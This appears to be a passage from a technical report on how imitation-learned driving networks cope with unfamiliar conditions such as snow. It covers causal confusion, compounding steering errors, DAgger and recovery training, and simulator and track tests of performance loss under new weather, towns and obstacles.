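The simulator test was closed-loop, which normally reveals more than an open-loop test, but it was misleading here because the simulator contained the same distortions as the training data. A test with artificial snow could mislead engineers in the same way if the network had trained on snow generated by the same software.

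### Extra information can make driving worse

Some misleading cues are consequences of the driver's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary network that learns to brake by imitating a human driver. The network receives an image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can predict the human's braking very well from the light alone, but on the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light doesn't come on until somebody brakes.

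The brake light example is a thought experiment, but the researchers tested the idea on simpler tasks. They trained networks by imitation to drive an underpowered car up a hill, control a one-legged hopping robot and play three Atari games. In one version of each task, the input also included the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it hadn't trained on, yet it scored worse when it played.

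A network may learn to repeat the driver's previous action because doing so is nearly always right. In a minute of driving recorded at ten images per second, a driver might brake once, for three seconds. A network that repeats the driver's previous action would be wrong on only two of the 600 images, when the braking starts and when it stops, so it would be 99.7% correct. But once the network is driving, the previous action is its own, so if it isn't already braking, it won't start.

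De Haan and colleagues' evidence about driving comes from an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's recent path was better at predicting driving data held out from training than one without it, but drove only 54% as far. It needed an average of 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The results varied a lot between runs, and Wang's group had not tested whether copying past behaviour was the cause. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues' own experiments used simplified environments, with the misleading signal added on purpose. It also describes copying the previous action as a widespread problem when networks receive a history of observations.

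The evidence for causal confusion in real cars is indirect, but the mechanism is simple and the pattern keeps appearing. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) also describe networks that have low open-loop error but perform poorly once they are in control.

More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, because they all contain the link between one action and the next. De Haan and colleagues solved it by training one network to work with any selection of its inputs, then letting it act with different selections and keeping the one that earned the highest reward. A few dozen trials were enough to identify the inputs that mattered in the hill and hopping tasks, but such trials would be dangerous on a real road.

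The same weakness could affect speed control in snow. On a dry highway, a car's current speed is an excellent predictor of its speed a moment later. A network that has learned to rely on current speed might keep driving at 100 km/h as snow covers the road.

### Why networks often do better than the theory suggests

Networks often work outside the conditions they trained in. The first ALVINN learned entirely from computer-drawn roads and then steered a van along a real path. PilotNet followed a snow-covered road in New Jersey. The theoretical bounds are upper limits on error, so a network with a bound of 100% may still make few errors. Even Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that adapting to new conditions clearly works in practice when the old and new conditions are related.

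The strongest evidence on this side comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar images. A model's accuracy on familiar images was closely linked to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, which would not be expected if changes in conditions affected models arbitrarily. On a suitably stretched scale, the models' results lay almost on a straight line. The line accounted for 99% of the variation between models for images with artificial fog and 98% for newer satellite images.

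This is good evidence that improving a network on familiar data often improves it elsewhere. But accuracy still fell substantially in many of these tests. The link was also weaker in some cases. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on a large general image collection, but only 54% among the others.

For tissue samples, a model's accuracy at familiar hospitals was a poor guide to its accuracy at a new one. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new hospital. The difference came largely from how the hospitals stained and photographed the tissue.

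Snow could follow either pattern. If it behaves like the artificial fog, a company could improve its cars' winter driving by improving their summer driving. If it behaves like the new hospital, two networks with the same dry-road score could differ greatly in snow. Miller and colleagues' tests also don't capture how one driving mistake can affect what the car faces next, because a wrong answer about one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) reports that imitation-based and hybrid driving systems have proved brittle when conditions differ from their training data and in rare interactions with other traffic.

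A good score on dry roads guarantees nothing about performance on snow. But theory that allows for any possible change in conditions is too pessimistic as a forecast, because real roads in winter have a lot in common with the same roads in summer. The only way to find out how much performance drops on snow is to measure it.

### What would make transfer to snow likely

For snowy roads, one of Zhao's requirements for a network to work in new conditions means roughly that something the network has learned to use must still be visible. Guard rails, trees and other cars usually stay visible in snow. PilotNet used parked cars and the edge of the grass on roads without painted lines, but a network trained only on freshly painted highways may never have needed to learn such cues.

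The training data must also include roads where unreliable cues fail. If it includes roads with worn lines, roads with no lines, and roads with misleading old markings, a network that relies only on paint will make mistakes in training and have to learn to use other cues. An extra hour of driving on an unmarked country road may therefore help more than a hundred extra hours on the same highway.

The requirement behind λ is that one way of driving must suit both conditions. This is almost certainly possible for visible snow, because people use the same eyes on dry and snowy roads and adjust their speed to what they see. It may be impossible for black ice if the car has only a camera.

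Training also has to favour cues that still work when conditions change. Minimising the average error doesn't ensure this, as the banners show. Zhao discusses training for the group of conditions in which the car does worst, instead of for the average. In the invented example, engineers would then concentrate on snow, where the car fails every 20 km, a problem that is easy to miss in the overall rate of one failure per 6,700 km.

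Zhao's list concerns predictions, so it leaves out how the car responds on a slippery road.

PilotNet's drive in New Jersey met at least some of these conditions, since NVIDIA's training recordings included snow and roads without lane markings. The drive is therefore good evidence that a network with varied training can follow a snowy road, but weak evidence that one trained only on dry highways could.

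## How small steering errors build up

A network can steer almost perfectly on recorded images and still leave the road, because when it drives a car, each error changes the next image it receives. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h in the middle of a standard US highway lane, and the network points it half a degree away from the direction of the road. The car moves sideways by 17 centimetres a second. After three seconds it is half a metre off-centre, further out than the human driver usually was in the training recordings. The image is now slightly unfamiliar, so the next steering command is likely to be a little worse, and the next image even less familiar. If nothing corrects the drift, the wheels reach the lane line after about five and a half seconds.

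Snow causes one distribution shift, and the network's own steering can then cause another. Training on shifted and rotated images teaches a network to steer back when it drifts. This kind of training stopped Bojarski and colleagues' robot from wandering off its bicycle path, but it teaches corrections only for the kind of road in the images and for a car that responds as it does on that road.

### The quadratic bound

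Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage such errors can do. They treat a drive as a series of T decisions. In the situations that a human expert encounters, the network chooses wrongly with probability ε. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 0 if the car is in its lane and 1 if it isn't. The result is:

network's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

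Until its first mistake, the network has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is still in the expert's situations, where the network's error rate is ε. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε no longer describes the network's error rate. The proof assumes the worst case, a penalty of 1 at every remaining step. These penalties add up to at most T, and multiplying that by the chance of a mistake gives T²ε. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the total would be only Tε.

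One minute of driving at 30 decisions a second is 1,800 steps. The last row of the table is calculated for an imaginary car that never recovers from a mistake and is equally likely to make its first mistake at any step.

| | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes if they don't affect later steps (Tε) | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Limit on the extra cost (T²ε) | 324 | 3,240 |
| Average steps lost if the car never recovers | 153 | 966 |

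If snow made ε ten times larger, the bound would be 3,240 lost steps, which is useless for a drive of only 1,800 steps. Even the car that never recovers would still complete almost half of its steps on average. The bound stops being useful once T is larger than 1/ε, which happens after about five and a half minutes in the left-hand column and 33 seconds in the right-hand one.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost does grow with T². Driving need not be one of them, because the proof doesn't account for whether the car can recover from an error, and PilotNet clearly could. At 100 km/h and 30 decisions a second, its 500 km between failures took five hours and 540,000 decisions. It can't have made that many decisions without some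 small steering errors, so it must have been correcting them.

The bound also requires ε, the error rate, to be measured on the same kind of road as the drive, so a rate measured on summer roads can't be used for a drive on snow. Applying the bound to steering also requires deciding how many degrees off counts as a mistake.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that trains the network on the situations its own driving leads to. For a car, it would work like this:

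1. A human expert drives while software records each image with the expert's steering. A first network trains on the recordings.
2. The network drives, and the software records the images it encounters, including those from bad positions.
3. The expert gives the correct steering for each of these images.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new network trains on the whole collection.
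5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the network that does best in validation.

The expert can take control part of the time in the early rounds, because a poor network driving alone may fill the collection with situations that a better one would never get into.

The bound for the resulting network is:

network's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε_N + a constant

ε_N is the error rate of the best single network on the situations collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. Suppose the expert can always undo a mistake within a second, so u is 30. With 1,800 steps and an ε_N of 0.0001, the middle term is 5.4, compared with 324 before. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε_N also counts errors in awkward positions that the expert never got into and will probably be larger than ε.

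The improvement depends on u being small. On dry asphalt, an expert who takes over when the car is half a metre off-centre can return it to the middle of the lane in a second or two. On ice, one wrong action may start a slide that no expert can stop, so u can be nearly as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a very simple program steered it five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Whenever the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track. With ordinary imitation, recording more laps by the human expert didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15 rounds, or roughly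 50 minutes of driving.

The same problem appeared in a Super Mario game. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right up against one. The imitator trained on these recordings often got stuck in that position. DAgger recorded the imitator stuck there and added the expert's way out to the training data.

### Collecting corrections on ice

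DAgger requires the network to make mistakes while it is driving. A racing game puts a kart that falls off the track back in the middle, but a real car that slides off an icy road may hit a tree. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when the network makes the most mistakes. A safety driver can take over, but a cautious one will do so before the car reaches the positions from which it most needs to learn to recover.

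The expert's answers are also harder to get. If the expert labels the images afterwards, they must judge the steering without feeling how the car was responding. The right amount of steering on a slippery bend depends on grip, which the image may not show. If the expert steers during the drive, the car follows the expert's steering, so the recording no longer contains the network's own errors.

Changing weather also makes DAgger difficult to use on snowy roads, because the method needs repeated rounds of driving. By the second round, a plough may have cleared the road or the sun may have turned the ice to slush. A closed test track reduces the danger, and a cold enough one also keeps the surface more constant, but it lacks the traffic, wheel tracks and ploughed banks of a public highway.

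### Waymo's 60 days of recordings

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) looked for a way to teach recovery without putting an expert in new situations. The system is old for the field, but the experiment separates lane-following from recovery unusually clearly. They trained a network for Waymo on nearly 30 million examples of human driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving and 20 times as many hours as NVIDIA collected in 2016.

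Other software gave their network a drawing of the scene from above, 80 metres by 80, with the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, intended route and other road users already marked. The network output a path for the next two seconds, which a controller then followed. Because it didn't have to interpret camera images, it had a much easier job than a network that must also find a snow-covered road, and misreading those images can't have caused any failures.

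In simulation, a network trained by plain imitation followed straight and curved lanes well, and stopped for stop signs and red lights. But when the team started the car off-centre and at an angle to the lane as it approached a bend, the network failed to recover in all 20 variations of the test. In many runs with a parked car ahead, it got stuck behind the car or hit it, even though there was room to pass. The team had already removed the car's past movement from half of the network's training examples, so copying past behaviour is unlikely to explain these failures.

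Bansal and colleagues altered some of the recorded paths to add the missing examples of recovery. They moved the midpoint of a path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new point to the original end. The second half of the curve gave the network an example of how to get back. Altered examples counted for a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

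With these examples alone, the car recovered in half of the variations, the ones with lower starting speeds. The team also added penalties for overlapping another road user, leaving the road or straying from the intended path. Some of the altered paths led into other vehicles or off the road, so the network could learn to avoid accidents that were missing from the recorded human driving. The penalties made no difference to recovery until the team also reduced the influence of the human's path on training, either by halving its weight or by ignoring it in a random half of the examples. With either change, the car recovered in all 20 variations.

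The version that ignored the human's path half the time also did better with the parked car, hitting it in 10% of runs, while the others hit it in about half. Twice, when it came up fast behind a slow car, it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. Waymo used it to drive a real car, but Bansal and colleagues write that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

The network trained by plain imitation drove far worse than the final version, but it would have scored better on an open-loop test because it predicted the human's path more accurately on 10,000 ordinary recorded examples.

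The method should work only partly on snow. Bansal and colleagues discarded altered paths that curved too sharply to be practical, but a curve that a car can follow on asphalt may be too sharp on snow. Recovery paths for snow would need gentler curves, lower speeds, or both, and whoever generates them would need to know how much grip the tires would have.

### When errors need not grow this way

For years, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can do much better than that bound suggests. The original argument starts from an error rate per step and multiplies by T to get the chance of a mistake somewhere in the drive. Foster and colleagues work out that chance directly, from the number of complete drives in the training data. If each step costs at most 1 and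 the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability 1 − δ:

extra cost ≤ 8T × ln(2M ÷ δ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of recorded drives and M is the number of networks that training could choose from. With 10,000 one-minute drives, 1,000 possible networks and a δ of 0.05, the limit is about 15 of the 1,800 steps. Real training chooses from far more networks, so the 15 is not a prediction for any car. The formula is important because doubling the length of the drive only doubles the limit instead of quadrupling it.

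The guarantee requires that one of the possible networks match the expert exactly. The same network must drive at every step, or the networks for different steps must share most of their internal numbers, because using a separate network for each step brings back the quadratic growth. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The recordings must come from the environment in which the network will drive. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on the guarantee for every task.

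Foster and colleagues also tested how the length of a task affects an imitator. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 500 hardly changed how far the imitator fell short of the expert, when the expert's total score was set to 1 at every length. In a simple game where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, longer drives made the imitator slightly worse, which the researchers attributed to longer drives requiring a somewhat more complex network. Each imitator had the same design as its expert, so an exact match was possible, which nobody can ensure when the expert is a human driver.

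### Does snow meet the conditions?

Self-driving cars normally meet the condition of using the same network at every step, even in snow. The other conditions are much harder to meet.

The guarantee doesn't apply to a network trained on dry roads and used on snowy ones, because the environment has changed. Training on recordings of snowy drives would make it apply, but only those drives would count towards n. With only four one-minute drives in snow, the limit in the example above would be over 38,000 lost steps out of 1,800, so it would guarantee nothing.

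A network with only a camera may also be unable to match the expert exactly on black ice, because it can't feel the steering go light as a person can. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best available network has some error rate per step, the performance gap between basic imitation and the expert can again grow with T². The logarithmic loss avoids this only if the best network stays close to the expert over whole drives, which is a stricter requirement than a low error rate per step.

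Human drivers also disagree more in snow, where one may follow the wheel tracks and another may keep to where the lane should be. When the expert's choices vary in the same situation, the number of recordings required can grow with T² in the worst case, and consulting the expert during training doesn't remove the problem. The problem is smaller if no single choice has much long-term effect, which is more likely on a dry road than on ice.

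Foster and colleagues still expect plain imitation to be unstable sometimes in practice and interactive training to help, but they consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain when either happens. Their result implies that the difficulty in snow depends on whether there are enough recordings and whether the network receives the information the driver was using, rather than on the length of the drive.

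### Practising in a closed loop

Closed-loop training exposes the network to the results of its own steering before it drives on a real road. Examples include reinforcement learning in a simulator and DAgger. Bansal and colleagues expected simulated practice in rare and difficult situations to be the key to improving networks like theirs.

Li and colleagues' system, which learns to drive by predicting what will happen next, is more directly relevant to drift in snow. Its driving network can practise on those predictions, where a steering error changes the next situation it has to handle. These mistakes endanger no one, which removes the main obstacle to using DAgger on ice. But the system's model of the car leaves out friction, so the network couldn't learn from it how to recover from a skid.

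## How much driving systems lose in tests under unfamiliar conditions

Researchers mainly use closed-loop tests in simulators to measure how much worse a network drives in unfamiliar conditions. In a simulator, a crash does no harm and the weather stays the same throughout the test.

### New towns and new weather

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained a network on 10 hours of driving in one town of the CARLA simulator. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn right", and controlled the steering, throttle and brake. A drive succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without hitting anything.

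With no other traffic, the network completed 97% of its drives in the training town and weather, 96% in new weather and 66% in a new town. With moderate traffic, it completed 83%, 77% and 49%. The completion rate fell by over 30 percentage points in the new town and by at most six in new weather. But the new weather in this CARLA test was mild, with wet roads and light rain at sunset and no snow, and the network had already trained on heavy rain at noon and on clear sunsets.

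In the new town without traffic, the network did much better in the new weather (90%) than in the weather it had trained in (66%), which is hard to explain. Other researchers had seen the same discrepancy. Networks of identical design could differ in success by up to 42%, depending only on their random starting numbers and the order of the training examples, so a gap of a few points in a test like this means little.

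When the training data grew from 10 to 100 hours of recordings from the same town, success in the empty new town in new weather fell from about 90% to 55%, mostly because the car ran out of time. Codevilla and colleagues found that as the data grew, cars more often stopped and never set off again. This is another case of causal confusion, since stationary cars in the recordings nearly always remained stationary.

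### Changing one, two or three things

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) divided driving conditions into five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained networks on 14 recorded drives in a single setting, a dry summer day in the countryside with cars, then tested them in settings that differed from it in up to three factors.

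The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that uses recordings of real drives to generate the view from wherever the simulated car goes, much as NVIDIA's simulator did for PilotNet. A full episode lasted 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or just under seven seconds. The car succeeded if it reached the end without a collision, leaving the road, or any other event that stopped the episode early. Each network drove 100 episodes in the training setting and 100 in each new one.

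The team compared several kinds of network. One was convolutional, like PilotNet. Another was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to combine, however far apart they are. In a third kind, a large network already trained on general pictures computed a description of each image, known as its features, and a small vision transformer learned to drive from those features. The best features came from BLIP-2, a network trained to connect pictures with text.

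| Network | No change | One factor changed | Two changed | Three changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 100% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Vision transformer | 100% | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89% | 88% | 90% |

All three systems had a perfect score in the setting they trained in, so an engineer who tested them only there would have had no reason to prefer one over another. For the two networks without pretrained features, most of the loss came with the first change. The convolutional network lost 59 points when one factor changed and hardly any more when the next two did.

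Pretrained features made a larger difference than anything else the team tried, but the best ones are too slow for a car. BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. DINO, a faster network, took about 40 milliseconds, so a car could plausibly use its features. They averaged 84% in new settings, compared with 88.5% for BLIP-2's and 57% for the plain vision transformer.

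Showing a network the last 16 frames instead of one didn't help. The vision transformer given these frames succeeded in an average of 49% of episodes in new settings. It had succeeded in only 61% in its own training setting, and it lost almost nothing when one factor changed. Mallak and Maalouf describe networks with a history as more resilient to a first change because of this small loss, but the network's low starting rate also left much less room for a drop.

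### What each change cost

The networks lost an average of 31 points when conditions changed from countryside to city, and the same from day to night. They lost about 10 points when animals replaced cars and about 7 in rain. The loss was about 10 points from summer to autumn and 15 from summer to spring.

The largest seasonal loss, 85 points when a network trained in autumn was tested in spring, is probably weak evidence of how much the seasons matter. The only autumn-trained network that Mallak and Maalouf describe learned from a single recorded drive, which may have included very few kinds of bend.

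When several conditions changed at once, the loss wasn't simply the sum of the separate losses. City and night together lowered performance by 29 points, slightly less than either alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see in a city at night, which would explain why the combination was no worse. Going from spring to summer and from day to night lowered performance by 81 points. The loss was only about 25 points when summer became winter, dry weather became snow and animals replaced cars, so snow was not the worst case.

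### Ninety-nine per cent in the snow

The vision transformer with BLIP-2 features did even better in snow. It was trained only on dry summer days in the countryside, but it succeeded 99.1% of the time on country roads in winter snow.

| Test setting | Success |
|---|---|
| Countryside, summer, dry, day (as in training) | 100% |
| Countryside, winter, snow, day | 99.1% |
| Countryside, summer, dry, night | 92.1% |
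| City, summer, dry, night | 84.8% |
| City, summer, rain, day | 80.7% |
| City, summer, dry, day | 60.6% |

A network trained without winter driving lost less than one point in snow, but 39 points on a dry city street in daylight. This is probably partly because the general pictures used to train BLIP-2 included snowy ones, so white roads were new to the driving network but not to the features it used. The snowy roads were also country roads, like those the network had trained on, and a bend between trees has the same shape in winter.

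The difference between 99.1% and 60.6% may also come partly from differences in the roads. In the city, the network's success rate was 20 points higher in rain than in dry weather, and 24 points higher at night than by day. Street lighting might explain the higher rate at night, but it can't explain the higher rate in rain. Different roads are a likelier explanation. VISTA builds each setting from drives recorded in those conditions, so the snowy and dry drives may not follow the same route. If the dry city recordings had sharper bends than the rainy ones, the network would fail more often in them whatever the weather.

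### What seven seconds of replayed video can't test

Mallak and Maalouf changed what the camera saw but mention no change in the tyres' grip, so the simulated car presumably responded to steering on snow as it would have on asphalt. Their snow result therefore covers only a change in the road's appearance, not a change in what the car should do or how it responds.

It's also unclear how much the networks controlled the speed. According to the main text, they output steering and throttle, but the appendix mentions training only on the curvature of the car's path. If the speed came from the recording, a human driver had already slowed down for the snow.

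That driver had also chosen where to drive. If traffic had worn wheel tracks into the snow, the recorded path would follow them, and a simulated car that stayed near that path would be in the tracks without the network having to choose them. The other vehicles in a recording can't react to the simulated car, so a lorry won't brake or swerve if the car drifts towards it.

The short episodes also make the networks look more reliable than they are. At 50 km/h, the car covers 93 metres in about seven seconds before the test ends, so the test would miss any drift that takes ten seconds to build up. If failures were equally likely at any moment, a success rate of 99.1% would mean one failure about every 12 minutes, and 60.6% would mean one about every 13 seconds. By comparison, PilotNet could drive for hours on a highway between failures.

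Because of these limits, the 99.1% figure can't be used as a measure of driving in snow. The limits apply to every setting, so they don't explain why the results were better in snow than in the city.

### Training in winter

Mallak and Maalouf also tested which season provides the best training data. They trained the plain vision transformer on five daytime drives in the countryside, all from one season (summer, spring or snowy winter). When one factor changed, the winter-trained network succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 77% for spring and 65% for summer. They conclude that training in snow best prepares the network for a single change.

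The comparison between the summer-trained and winter-trained networks is probably unfair. The paper reports results for 16 combinations of factors, and only one differs from the winter setting in a single factor. It replaces cars with animals, one of the mildest changes. The summer-trained network's single-factor changes included night and the city, the two hardest. If the winter-trained network was tested in the same 16 settings, its 98% shows only that it still performed well when animals replaced cars.

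The later columns are more balanced between summer and winter training. With two changes, the summer-trained network scored 50% and the winter-trained network 49%. With three, winter led by 40% to 36%. Averaged over all the new settings, summer led by 52% to 51%. Spring was behind both in all three comparisons. On this evidence, winter recordings are about as useful as summer ones for driving in general, though the winter-trained network had the advantage of having seen snow.

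The reported benefit of more data is also smaller when the drives compared are from the same season. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from training on 14 drives instead of 5, but the 14 drives were from summer and the 5 from spring. The network trained on 5 summer drives averaged 52.4% and the one trained on 14 averaged 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points.

Training in an additional setting helped more where the network was weakest. Adding night drives in the countryside to the training of the network with BLIP-2 features raised its success on dry city streets by day from 61% to 70%, while its success in snow stayed at 99%. Adding city drives as well lowered its success in snow to 94%.

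### The same road with one thing changed

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests models on 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, with an average length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic, so differences between roads don't affect the comparison. The first route contains an ordinary CARLA situation, and the second changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian who crosses the road with an animal. There are 17 new types of scenario, none of which the tested models had trained on.

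They tested seven learned models, and the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% from the familiar routes to the changed ones. This is a relative loss, so it isn't directly comparable with Mallak and Maalouf's figures, which are in percentage points. The average loss in percentage points was 15. Orion had the smallest relative loss, falling from 52% to 46%, and PlanT 2.0 had the largest, falling from 85% to 58%. PlanT 2.0 still had a higher success rate than Orion on the changed routes, so a model that loses less doesn't necessarily drive better.

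To compare types of change, Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the success rate with CARLA's driving score, which rewards progress and penalises infractions:

combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate ÷ (driving score + success rate)

TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, got a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1 on the changed routes, for a combined score of 67.5. The combined score favours models that do well on both measures, and it is 0 if no run succeeds, however far the car got.

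Four of the seven models had a combined score above 70 on the familiar routes. Their average losses depended heavily on what had changed:

| What changed | Example | Loss of combined score |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour the car needs | Waiting behind something that blocks the whole road | 53.6% |
| The look or position of something to steer around | A parked car at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| The look of something to brake for | An animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
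| Something the car should ignore | A construction site in the opposite lane | 4.4% |

The models were good at braking for things that looked unfamiliar. Covering stop signs with stickers or snow had no effect on three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, committed a stop-sign infraction in 33% of runs, up from 6%. It recognised the signs but stopped too far back from the line, which the simulator penalised, though it would be a minor fault on a real road.

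Steering around obstacles was much harder. With unfamiliar objects blocking part of the lane, the four models' combined scores were between 11 and 23, even when the objects were large and in plain view. At a construction site, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when the warning sign was missing, and PlanT 2.0's fell from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones were gone and only the sign remained. TransFuser++ had apparently learned to steer around the sign, and PlanT 2.0 around the cones, rather than around whatever blocked the lane.

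### When lane-following is the wrong thing to do

The largest losses came in scenarios where the car had to do something it had rarely or never done in training. In one, a small group of people walks along the lane ahead of the car, which can either follow them slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo hit them in 87% of runs. In another, lorries, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car has to stop and wait a minute for them to disappear. Gerstenecker and colleagues show TransFuser++ correctly detecting a vehicle across the road but still planning to drive on at full speed.

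The most extreme scenario puts a wall across the road. The combined score fell from about 100 to 0 for all four models. In four out of five cases, the wall showed a life-size photograph of a road, and some models steered along the road in the picture. The photograph would fool a camera, but TransFuser++ also had lidar and still hit the wall. No model succeeded in the case without a photograph either, so the picture can't be the whole explanation.

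The size of these losses depends partly on the comparison. In the wall, blocked-road and pedestrian scenarios, the familiar route has no obstacle, so the car only has to follow the road. In the animal scenarios, the familiar route already has a pedestrian to brake for. A fall from 100 to 0 therefore reflects the change from following an empty road to stopping for a wall, which is much bigger than the change from braking for a pedestrian to braking for a deer. The comparison with an empty road is still useful for judging lane-following, because it shows that the same models were nearly perfect at following a stretch of road but couldn't stop when following it became dangerous.

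Better perception alone would not have prevented these losses. PlanT 2.0 doesn't use cameras or lidar, because it gets the exact position of every object from the simulator. It had the best score of the seven models on the familiar routes but lost 25% of its combined score on the changed ones, more than any of the models that had to detect objects. On blocked roads it lost nearly 70%.

A driving program with hand-written rules lost only 1.7%, which shows that the changed routes were not much harder for a driver equipped to handle them. Gerstenecker and colleagues used the program mainly to check that each route could be driven. They extended it to handle their new scenarios and gave it the simulator's perfect information, so its small loss isn't evidence that rules are better than learning.

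Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their scores from simulation carry over to real roads. The simulated routes have no snowfall or slippery surfaces, but they include problems similar to some that winter can cause. A ploughed heap of snow in the lane is, like a hay bale, an obstacle of unfamiliar shape, and a snowdrift across the road requires a car to stop and wait.

### Water on the windscreen

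Physical tests avoid the doubts about simulators, but they are much smaller. The US motoring organisation AAA tested driver assistance in four popular cars from model year 2020 for its report *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). A nozzle above the windscreen sprayed a litre of water a minute over the whole glass, with the wipers on. The lane was about 580 metres long and nearly straight, with clear lines on both sides. Each car drove it at 45 mph (72 km/h), four times dry and four times with the spray, while the driver kept only a light touch on the wheel.

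The cars crossed a lane line in 11 of the 16 wet runs (69%). The Volkswagen Tiguan left its lane in all four of its wet runs, and the Toyota RAV4 did so in two of its four, as well as in one dry run. The Hyundai Santa Fe kept further to the left than usual at first, then returned to its normal line. The Buick Enclave wandered from side to side in both wet and dry runs, but more widely and more often in the wet.

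AAA also tested automatic emergency braking with a soft dummy car standing in the lane. With water sprayed on the windscreen, the cars hit it in two of 12 runs (17%) at 25 mph (40 km/h) and four of 12 (33%) at 35 mph (56 km/h). These figures cover three cars, each tested four times at each speed. They exclude the Volkswagen because it turned out to brake by radar alone, and the engineers hadn't sprayed any radar. Bugs and dirt stamped onto the windscreen caused no collisions and did not make lane keeping worse.

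AAA's *Rained Out* reports that the spray never reached the pavement or the tyres, so every failure came from the camera's impaired view. In real rain the cars would also have had less grip. The release also reports that the systems gave no warning under these conditions, so the driver would have had to notice the problem unaided.

Water on the road seems to affect a camera less than water on the windscreen. The U.S. Department of Transportation tested Level 2 cars in bad weather in 2018 and 2019, and found that they still detected lane lines in the vast majority of runs in rain and on wet pavement. This is compatible with AAA's result, because a wet line is still visible through a clean windscreen, while a sheet of water just in front of the lens distorts everything behind it.

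Buyers can't learn much from safety ratings about how driving systems handle bad weather. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), a test protocol from an insurer-funded US road-safety institute, specifies flat, straight roads with clear lane lines and no rain, snow or fog. These conditions are reasonable for ratings that mostly concern whether a car keeps its driver attentive. In separate road tests of five systems, IIHS engineers examined lane-keeping on curves and hills, where these systems have more trouble.

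### Which changes cost the most

Scores fell most when the situation required different behaviour. Four models that could follow a road almost perfectly lost more than half their combined score when they had to do something other than follow the road, and all of it when they faced a wall. The baseline makes that loss look larger than it is, but PlanT 2.0 failed even with perfect information, which suggests that the problem is real and lies in deciding what to do.

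Networks also did worse on unfamiliar types of road. Codevilla and colleagues' network lost over 30 points in a new town, both on empty roads and in moderate traffic. Seven years later, in a different simulator, Mallak and Maalouf's networks lost about as much in the city. The network with pretrained features still lost 39 points on dry city streets, although an unlucky choice of recordings may have made that loss larger.

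Lighting is harder to rank, because the loss depended on the network. Performance fell 31 points on average at night, but only 8 with BLIP-2 features. A team with good features could reasonably treat darkness as a smaller problem than it was on average.

Driving systems lost the least performance when only the appearance of things changed and the camera still had a clear view. Mild new weather lowered scores by a few points, a strange-looking object that the car had to brake for lowered them by 7%, and snow lowered the best network's score by less than one point. Losses were larger when the view was obstructed, as in AAA's tests with wet windscreens.

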